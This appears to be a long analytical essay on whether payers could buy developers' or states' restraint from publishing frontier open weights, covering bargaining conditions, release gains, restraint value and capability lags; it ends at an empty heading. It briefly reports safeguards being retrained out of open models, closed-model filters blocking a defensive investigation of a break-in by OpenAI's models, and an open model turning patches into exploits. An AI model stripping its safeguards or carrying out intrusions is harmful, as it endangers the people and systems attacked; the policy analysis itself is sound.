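# Paying developers and states not to release frontier AI weights

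## What would be bought, and from whom?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented machines, and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model as a service, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.

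Some researchers and officials fear that publishing the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could help people hack or develop biological weapons, and that nobody could then stop them. Others think open release does more good than harm. Where those who want fewer such releases lack the power to forbid them, they might offer the developer, or the state behind it, enough access to closed models, computing power, money or technical help to persuade it to keep its weights private.

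### What a developer gives away

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum of access that runs from systems a company uses only internally, through API access, to full publication of weights, data and code. A developer that has not published the weights can update its safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down. None of these measures works on copies of the weights that people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that nobody can recall released weights and that anyone can go on modifying and sharing them.

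Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove this safeguard. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Access to the weights also has uses that few people object to. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, outside researchers could do safety research on a near-frontier system.

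Release is a single act, which a developer can perform on any day and can never reverse. Restraint is a choice that the developer has to make again every day, and this makes it an odd thing to buy. Suppose a payer buys a year of restraint and the developer publishes in the thirteenth month. The payer can stop paying, but has only the year to show for the money. (For some models a year may be plenty, since other open models may have caught up by then.)

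A broken promise not to publish weights is at least easy to notice, because the release is public, whereas checking a promise not to train a model above some size requires inspectors or some other way to see inside data centres. Leaks are harder to judge, because weights are computer files and a developer that wanted to break its promise quietly could release them and claim they were stolen.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares safety practices across developers and jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, so a contract could not refer to one. It would have to specify which models it covers, for how long, and whether cases in the middle of Zhang's spectrum count as release, such as a developer giving its weights to a few hundred vetted laboratories.

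### One release undoes the restraint of the others

Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and nine keep theirs closed. If the tenth publishes its weights, anyone who wants to misuse such a model now has one, and the restraint of the other nine has achieved very little. Economists call this a weakest-link structure, in which the contributor who does least sets the protection everyone gets, just as a town is only as safe from flooding as the lowest stretch of its sea wall. The public can download a model as capable as the best one published, however many developers keep theirs closed.

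The example holds only if the ten models are equal. If the tenth developer's model is weaker than the rest, the other nine developers are still keeping the difference in capability out of circulation. In practice, that difference is mostly a time lag. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

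Hardware costs only partly limit the damage from a release. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than creating it, so many more actors could run one than could build one. A small number of potential releasers can therefore affect a very large number of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

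A shared interest in preventing a release does not mean anyone will pay to prevent it, though. If one state pays a developer not to release its weights, every other state gets the same protection for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### When a bargain is possible

A *holdout* is a firm or state that is able to release a frontier-capable model openly and that no agreement binds to refrain. An *inducement* is a benefit that someone offers the holdout in return for not releasing. Whether an inducement can work depends on four quantities:

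- G, the release gain: what the holdout expects to gain from open release compared with keeping the same model closed.
- W, the restraint value: what the holdout's restraint is worth to those who would pay for it.
- V, what the offer is worth to the holdout.
- C, what the offer costs the payers.

A bargain is possible only if the holdout values the offer (V) more than what it gives up (G), and the payers value restraint (W) more than what they spend (C).

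Suppose, for illustration, that G is $3 billion and W is $10 billion. A cash payment of $5 billion would leave the holdout $2 billion better off and the payers $5 billion better off, and any other payment between $3 billion and $10 billion would also benefit both. If W were only $2 billion, no cash payment would work, because the holdout would want at least $3 billion and the payers would offer at most $2 billion.

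Payment in kind might still succeed. Cash is worth the same to both sides, so V equals C, but the two can differ for other goods. Suppose that free use of the best closed models for the period of the deal is worth $4 billion to the holdout and costs the provider $1 billion in computing time and lost sales. Then both sides gain $1 billion, even though restraint is worth only $2 billion to the payers. This difference is the main reason to consider offering access instead of money, which would be simpler. But C can also exceed V. A payer who fears that a shipment of chips will end up in weapons research will count its cost at much more than the market price.

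The weakest-link structure makes paying harder to justify. If W is again $10 billion and four holdouts with equal models each have a G of $3 billion, the cheapest set of payments that satisfies all four comes to a little over $12 billion, which is more than their joint restraint is worth. Signing up only three of them for $9 billion is worse still, since the fourth can release and leave the payers with next to nothing. The payers have a similar problem among themselves. If the $10 billion is the sum of what five states would each pay, at $2 billion apiece, no state would meet even one holdout's price on its own.

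Neither side can look up the other's figure, G or W. G is negative for some developers, who would earn more from a closed model and would keep it closed without payment, so paying them buys nothing. Such a developer has an obvious reason to talk as if it were about to publish. W can also be negative, for anyone who thinks the release would do good on balance. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of release decisions, controlled access comes out best at 18.3 per cent of the parameter settings in the reference set, and open release with safeguards at 43.6 per cent. The result depends partly on how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

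### Inducements and threats

A threat can meet the same condition by penalizing release. If the penalty would cost the holdout T, the holdout will hold back whenever V + T exceeds G. In the example, a credible threat to close off markets worth $4 billion would be enough without any inducement. A payer has to hand over an inducement when it succeeds, but bears the expense of carrying out a threat only if the threat fails.

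Whether an offer is an inducement or a threat depends on the baseline, and the parties may not agree on one. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. An offer to relax those restrictions in return for not releasing weights is an inducement if the baseline is today's rules. A Chinese official who regards the restrictions as illegitimate would call it a promise to stop doing harm. Inducements can also turn into threats over time. Once a country's hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign model, the provider can penalize the country by cutting them off, whatever the two sides first called the arrangement.

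### Earlier proposals to trade benefits for restraint

Proposals of this kind for AI go back at least to 2023, when Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. This partnership of governments and companies would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them internationally. They suggested, as one of their more speculative ideas, that membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology could reward countries for joining a governance regime, such as one with stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They also noted that if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and spread easily, wide access could spread the danger too.

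Trager and colleagues relied more on threats. In their scheme, an International AI Organization would certify states, rather than firms, for compliance with minimum safety standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. A state might have to adopt the bans itself to be certified, which would make punishment the default instead of something that requires political will in each case. Inducements are a smaller part of the design. The organization, or a separate one, would share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits.

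The scheme covers frontier AI in general, and open-source models come up only in passing, but one mention bears directly on who might pay. Trager and colleagues remark that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in not letting smaller actors threaten them, "for instance through access to open-sourced models". If that is right, W is positive for Beijing as well as for Washington, and China could in principle both pay and be paid.

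*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives compensation a more central role. Its title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered peaceful nuclear technology alongside controls on its dangerous uses. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep non-members from undercutting them, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. Benefit sharing would compensate states for what they give up under the other two commitments. It could take the form of subsidised access to frontier models, dedicated computing capacity for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed version would let a recipient leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights. States would again be compensated for accepting safety rules for frontier AI, which might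 or might not forbid open release.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes closest to stating the bargaining condition. It groups the motives for sharing AI's benefits into three kinds: economic development in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. Payment for restraint belongs to the third. Leading states could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. If the promise is credible, a state that is behind might gain more by investing less in AI and taking its share than by entering a risky race. This is the condition V > G, applied to racing instead of release. The report also cautions, drawing on models of AI competition, that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and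 follower and so draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. A payment in technology can therefore increase the gain it was meant to outweigh.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025), a survey of the field, lists joint research laboratories, benefit sharing and trade as incentives that researchers had already proposed for attracting signatories to an AI treaty. The agreements it reviews mostly regulate training above a set amount of computing power, so a developer could comply with such an agreement and still publish the weights of any model it was allowed to train.

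Applying the idea to open weights therefore takes a significant extra step. GovAI's list of ways to share access to AI includes open-source models alongside APIs and user applications, so it treats open release as a benefit. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and cite this as a reason why deliberate benefit sharing might prove redundant. A deal that ended such releases would take a benefit away from countries that had no part in the deal. If the payers also want those countries' support, they may have to compensate them too, which adds to C.

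### Who releases strong open models

Most of the possible sellers are Chinese. In September 2026, Hedlin listed GLM 5.3 (Zhipu), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) among capable open-weight models. In France, Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). In the United States, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model, on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Companies that earn most of their money from closed models sometimes publish weights too. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight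 language models since 2019.

Paying one of the four Chinese companies would leave the other three free to release their weights. The Chinese government could bind all four at once, so it is the more natural party to a deal, though its reasons for favouring open release may differ from theirs. A deal with Beijing would still not bind Mistral, Nvidia or Amazon, so Western governments would have to restrain or pay their own firms as well.

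Some people want those governments to pay for release instead. Hedlin argues that the United States should promise a fixed sum, from a fund of tens of billions of dollars, to American laboratories that deliver frontier open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety. The prize would add directly to an American laboratory's G, so anyone who wanted to buy that laboratory's restraint would have to outbid the Treasury. Yet Hedlin also expects strong American open models to make an agreement with China easier, because the two governments could then make comparable commitments. A proposal from a country with no such models might look like a pretext for holding back China's industry. On that view, having these models would allow the United States to offer its own developers' restraint in negotiations.

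## What do firms and states gain from releasing weights?

Because the release gain, G, measures publication against keeping the same model closed, it is usually much smaller than the value of the model. A developer can sell API access whether or not it has published the weights, so revenue counts towards G only where the two cases differ. The cost of training drops out, because the developer has already paid it. For a firm:

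G = profit from selling the model if released − profit from selling it if closed + other gains from release

The last term covers benefits not reflected in sales of the model itself, such as improvements by outsiders, minus any help the release gives competitors.

G also depends on what others release. If people can already download an equally good model, a laboratory loses little by releasing its own, because it could not have charged much for it.

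### What a firm gains

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has said it publishes weights partly so that people abroad will use its models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Li also mentioned contributing to research.

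Z.ai's own experience since then suggests that openness may not be so necessary. Before officially releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, the company put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, under the name Ox-Alpha and without saying who had made it. Within a week it was the most used model there, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Neither downloadable weights nor Z.ai's name can have attracted those users. (Anonymous test models are often free, though, and that would draw a crowd anyway.)

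Once people use a model, its developer can charge for running it. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times that of a year earlier, and 86.5 per cent of it came from the API and related cloud services. The API's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 24.6 per cent. This gave the API a gross profit of about $30 million, while the company spent $317 million on research and development. *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), from MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory listed in Hong Kong, reports revenue of $116.6 million, a gross margin of 17.9 per cent and research spending of $296.9 million. By comparison, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples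 in first half, loss narrows*.

None of these figures measures G, because the laboratories would have earned some of the money with closed models. MiniMax, for example, made 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, but more than a third of its total revenue came from its own apps, which people use without downloading weights.

Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In the first half of 2026, this on-premises business supplied only 13.5 per cent of revenue, and on-premises sales were 20.5 per cent lower than a year before. Customers who can download the weights for free have less reason to buy a licence. However, Z.ai attributes the fall to choosing its projects more carefully, and on-premises revenue had doubled in 2025, when the company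 was already publishing weights.

Some customers will not send their data to a foreign server, or to anyone else's server at all. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the prominent open models, used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's models. Uren reports that the safety filters on closed models had blocked the work, and that Hugging Face kept its sensitive data in-house by running GLM on its own hardware. Z.ai had published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the weights for free, so it gained publicity but no right to a fee. A closed developer can also serve many such customers by installing its model in their data centres under contract. It mainly loses those who want to modify the weights freely or who worry that the contract will end.

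Outsiders also improve open models by retraining them for new tasks and finding faults, and the developer can use what they learn in its next model. Z.ai similarly tells its shareholders that wide distribution brings in feedback from real tasks. Privately run copies send nothing back, however, so Z.ai gets this feedback only when people use its own service or publish what they have done. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) comes closest to measuring such gains. Jamison and Yu counted how many developers built on each of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and scored each model's openness from 0 to 1. Having a hundred more outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model, on a scale where the best model in the sample scored 0.575. That would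 be a large effect, but the average model had only about 24 such developers, and the estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models.

Jamison and Yu then worked out what the companies must have expected to gain for their choices to make sense. The immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness, so they conclude that long-run gains made up the rest. This assumes the companies judged their interests correctly. If Meta overestimated the benefits of openness, its mistake would appear in the results as a long-run gain.

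Their result is a poor estimate of G mainly because every model in the sample had downloadable weights. Openness scores differed because of licences, disclosure of training data and similar factors, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and doesn't compare either with closed models. One finding may still matter for frontier models. Greater openness attracted more outside developers to weak models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative above a quality score of about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because few people have the hardware to run and retrain the best models.

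A release can also hurt a rival that sells access to its models. Uren repeats a claim that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Axios described the source of the claim as close to the Trump administration. If the claim is true, the laboratories presumably expect open models to cost them money. The releaser gains from a rival's loss only if it wins the customers itself or earns its money from something else. Meta wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, but Z.ai has no comparable second business.

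People often cite recruitment as another benefit, since many researchers like to work on things they can show to others, but measurements of the effect are hard to find. MiniMax's payroll gives some idea of the scale. The company spent $68.9 million on its 568 employees in the first half of 2026, so if a reputation for openness let it hire equally good people for 10 per cent less, it would save about $14 million a year. The benefit could be far larger if openness attracted a researcher who was essential to the next model's success.

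### What a firm gives up

Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open model, so its developer has to compete with other hosts. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found sixteen companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They measured usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by listed prices. Open models handled 20.7 per cent of the tokens but earned 4.2 per cent of the revenue. The average price of open models, weighted by usage, was about 16 per cent of that of closed models, although open models scored about 90 per cent as well on a test of graduate-level science. Many customers paid for closed models when an open one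 was cheaper and did better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue suggest that brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and distrust of foreign models may explain this, but they could not separate the effects of each.

Use of open models has since grown greatly. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts their share of tokens at 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. These shares imply that a token from an open model brought in roughly a tenth as much revenue as one from a closed model.

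OpenRouter publishes unusually detailed data, but Nagle and Yue estimate that it accounted for just under 1 per cent of the market in 2025. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that its figures leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try an unfamiliar open model. The data also leave out people who run open models on their own machines, which affects estimates of adoption but not of revenue, because those people pay the developer nothing.

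Token counts also exaggerate use by AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their earlier work each time. By November 2026, customers whose usage looked like that of agents generated 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. One model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November.

Estimating what a laboratory loses by releasing a model's weights requires knowing how much more it could charge if the same model were closed. The gap between open and closed prices is a poor guide, because customers pay a premium to Anthropic or OpenAI that they might not pay to a less familiar company. Studies of how customers respond to price do not settle the matter either, because they mainly compare different models and so do not show what would happen if one laboratory raised the price of one model. *State of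 AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter data, found that a price 10 per cent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) allowed for differences in capability and found an effect about ten times as large. Z.ai roughly doubled its average API price during 2026 while usage rose more than fortyfold, but its models were improving and the whole market was growing.

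Release also helps other laboratories, which can study the weights or build on them. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, for instance, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that the median frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, so the two months a rival might save by studying someone else's weights are much of a model's commercial life.

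### What a state gains

A government shares in its firms' gains through taxes and jobs, but it may also want things that no firm can charge for, such as independence from foreign suppliers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department later reversed the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an opinion piece critical of such controls, describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen.

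Open release gives this independence to the countries that download the weights, but the developer's home country doesn't need open release to have it. The Chinese government could have DeepSeek's models run on Chinese servers whether or not anyone in Brazil could download them, so China's own independence adds almost nothing to its G.

The importing countries have a lot at stake. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in its Sovereign AI Index. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in the newsletter Consensus Drift by a co-author of the index, counts 50 language-model projects in it. Of these, 43 publish their weights or have said they will. At least 23 build on someone else's open model. Of the 36 cases in which a project names such a model, 14 involve Meta's Llama, seven involve Mistral's models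 and five involve Qwen. Few of these projects could release a frontier model themselves, so most are not holdouts.

China may earn some goodwill by supplying open weights. Uren notes that its government has promoted AI as a global public good. But a supplier of downloaded weights has less influence than a supplier of API access, because it cannot withdraw access later.

Prestige probably matters too, though nobody can say how much. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported OpenRouter's weekly rankings under the title *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). But OpenRouter ranks closed models in the same list, so a country can gain this kind of prestige without releasing weights.

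A state might also hope to influence technical standards. If developers around the world write their software for Qwen, later Chinese models may have a ready market. Jamison and Yu mention standard-setting as a possible long-run motive, but their estimate does not separate it from the others. Qwen was still not widely used among the national projects at the end of 2025, although one new project adopted it each quarter that year.

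The strongest argument for a large national G is that a domestic industry can grow up around an open model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects companies using open models to earn more in total than the leading closed laboratories, with the money spread thinly among them. The laboratory that paid for the training might earn little of it, but a government can tax all of the companies. So G can be positive for the state even when it is negative for the developer. A government could get part of this benefit by having the laboratory license the weights only to domestic companies, but with hundreds of licensees the weights would probably leak.

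In the one estimate of what open models save their users, Nagle and Yue calculated that switching them all to closed models would have cost them between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025. This covers every open model and every country, so one laboratory's release would have been worth only a fraction of it to one country. The figure must be much higher now, given how quickly use has grown. The estimate also leaves out the value of retraining models for new purposes, which Nagle and Yue think could exceed the direct savings.

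In China, it is difficult to separate the firm's gain from the state's. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that outsiders cannot tell how far Chinese laboratories support themselves and how far they depend on subsidies. If a laboratory receives subsidies on condition that it publishes its weights, a foreign payer would also have to replace the subsidies it would lose by withholding them.

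The Chinese government may also be changing its mind. Uren cited reports in July 2026 that it was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. If it now considers these releases a danger to China, its G could be close to zero or negative.

### Which gains could money replace?

| Gain from release | Could money replace it? |
| --- | --- |
| Hosting and service revenue | Yes |
| Customers abroad | Partly. Low prices and advertising attract users, but not those who insist on holding the weights |
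| Damage to a rival's paid product | Yes, though the obvious payer is the rival, and competition authorities might object |
| Recruitment | Mostly, through higher pay |
| Outside improvements | Partly. A laboratory can hire testers and buy data, but it cannot order ideas that nobody has had yet |
| Trust of customers with sensitive data | Partly, by paying for private installations |
| Independence of importing countries | No. They need a model that nobody can withdraw |
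| National prestige | No |
| Influence over standards | Not directly, since it depends on people using the model |
| Domestic industry | Largely, through subsidies to the companies affected |

Cash might make the problem of prestige worse. A Chinese government that openly took American money to hold back its best laboratories would probably lose face, and would want more compensation for that. A joint research programme or a seat on a standards body might cost the payers less and be easier to defend at home.

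### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is about the size of Z.ai and spends $600 million a year on research. If it releases its next model, it will earn $240 million from its API over the following year at a gross margin of 25 per cent, for a gross profit of $60 million. These figures are close to double what Z.ai reported for half a year. A year is a reasonable period for counting one model's sales, since the typical frontier model on OpenRouter has lost about 96 per cent of its revenue share by then, according to Zhang and colleagues.

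The laboratory's G then depends on three things that it does not know:

- **Usage kept if closed.** Some users would go elsewhere if they could not download the weights. The Ox-Alpha test suggests that most might stay, and Li's remark suggests that most would leave. The range here is 20 to 80 per cent of the usage that the laboratory would serve after a release.
- **Price if closed.** With no other hosts selling the same model, the laboratory could charge more. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in Nagle and Yue's data, but an unfamiliar laboratory could hardly expect all of that. The range is one to three times the open price.
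- **Other gains from release.** Outside improvements, recruitment and the rest are worth between 2 and 20 per cent of the research budget, after subtracting the help to competitors. This range is a guess.

Serving a given amount of usage costs the same whether the model is open or closed. At a gross margin of 25 per cent, that cost is 0.75 times the open price. The profit from a closed model is therefore $240 million × usage kept × (price multiple − 0.75).

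| | Low G | Middle G | High G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage kept if closed | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Price if closed, as a multiple of the open price | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Other gains, as a share of research spending | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Profit if released | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Profit if closed | $432m | $90m | $12m |
| Other gains | $12m | $60m | $120m |
| **G** | **−$360m** | **$30m** | **$168m** |

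Every assumption in the low column lowers the estimate and every assumption in the high column raises it, so the two columns are extremes. In the low case, the laboratory would keep its model closed without payment.

G depends most on the price. With the other inputs held at their middle-case values, changing the price multiple moves G from $90 million at the open price to −$150 million at three times that price. Changing only the usage kept moves G from $84 million to −$24 million, and changing only the other gains moves it from $90 million to −$18 million.

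The middle figure is a hundredth of the $3 billion used as an earlier illustration. It covers one model from a fairly small company and leaves out everything the state might want. It could also be far too low if the laboratory needs openness to stay in business, because the loss would then be part of the value of the whole company.

Growth in API revenue, by contrast, reduces the gain from releasing weights. If API revenue doubled to $480 million while the other middle assumptions stayed the same, G would fall to zero, because the laboratory would give up more profit for the same long-run benefits. This may be one reason some developers have moved from open to closed release as their sales grew.

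G also depends on who else joins a deal, because the price a closed laboratory can charge depends on what others give away. Suppose the laboratory can charge only the open price while its rivals keep publishing, but 50% more once they all stop. Its G would fall from $90 million to $30 million if they all stopped, so the payers could offer each laboratory less. Customers would make up the difference through higher prices, and a competition authority might well call the arrangement a cartel.

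But if a laboratory breaks the deal while all the others keep it, it has the only new open model on the market. If that doubled its hosting revenue, its G would go back up to $90 million.

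## What is one actor's restraint worth to those who would pay?

A payer who persuades a developer to keep its weights private is usually buying time. The protection lasts until another developer publishes an equally capable model, or until the capability spreads in some other way, such as theft. The restraint value, W, depends on how long that takes and on what each month is worth:

W = months of delay × (harm avoided per month − benefits lost per month)

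Suppose a developer's restraint is worth 100 units a month to the payers for as long as no one else publishes an equal model. A twelve-month contract is worth 1,200 if no one does so during that time. If someone does after two months, the other ten months of restraint achieve nothing and W is 200, so payers who had agreed to pay 500 would lose 300.

The payers won't know in advance when someone else will release an equal model. Suppose three other laboratories would each take six months on average to release one, and each has the same chance of doing so every week until it does. The first release would then come after about two months on average. The expected delay is shorter when there are more potential releasers.

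### How long the delay might last

The estimate that open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. For each open model, AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When the models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines without help, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

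AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer such exercises and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Later estimates of the cyber lag fall in a similar range. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of about five months, but the capability anyone can download is now much higher than in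 July.

Open-weight models' lag in general capability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the first closed model with the same score became public, according to Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

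These figures show how long the restraint of the closed developers lasts. Someone paying an open developer needs a different figure, the time until the next open developer catches up, and in 2026 that was short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then the best open model for hacking, on 13 June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By mid-September GLM-5.3 had taken the lead, and Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it in November. The lead therefore changed hands about every seven weeks, so paying just one of these two companies to hold back would probably have bought around two months. (It might have bought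 slightly more, since laboratories learn from each other's weights.)

A deal with Beijing that covered every Chinese laboratory would buy a longer delay. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Who is delayed

The value of a month's delay depends largely on what defenders do with it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and at first gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived. Anthropic published the article and sells closed models, so it has an interest in the answer. Finding a vulnerability also protects users only once developers have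 fixed it and users have installed the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* considers the possibility that withholding delays the wrong people. Its welfare model compares four policies for an AI model that a laboratory has already built: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may be able to steal a withheld model or train a copy on its answers. Many defenders can't or won't do either. Opportunistic attackers, who would use a model if it were free and easy to get, have the fewest alternatives.

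The calculation assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders find an adequate substitute for the withheld model at constant yearly rates, λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). At the paper's baseline rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute after a year of withholding, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would have given both groups the model, so it would have raised the chance of having the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

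The main result covers the whole future, with later years counting for less at a discount rate ρ. Under withholding, a group's expected discounted time with the capability is:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

Even then, release may be the worse choice, because it also arms opportunistic attackers and nobody can reverse it. Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release raises the attackers' chance of having the capability after a year by 82 percentage points and the defenders' by only 22. Many defenders may find substitutes this quickly, since they can already buy access to closed models better than anything a holdout could publish. But access is not always enough. During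 the Hugging Face break-in, the safety filters on closed models blocked the defenders.

If the feared attacker is a state that already has an equally good model, restraint gives no protection against it. Restraint is worth most against people who have no other way to get the capability. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5 per cent of the paper's settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities. Narrowing or widening the ranges of all the inputs moves the overall share for controlled access between 7.7 and 32.3 per cent. Nobody has measured the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes.

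The paper also offers a way to check whether months of delay are worth equal amounts, as the 1,200-unit example assumed. Suppose selected defenders get the model at once, put protection in place at a rate μ, and face a public release after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before the release, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, is:

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

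With the baseline values (μ = 2.5), P is about 32 per cent for a two-month delay and 70 per cent for a year. Two months would provide nearly half the protection of twelve, and W would fall by less than the example suggests. But if defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers quick (λ_S = 4), P is only 11 per cent even for a year. In that case, payers might do better to spend their money on installing fixes faster.

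### Several sellers and several payers

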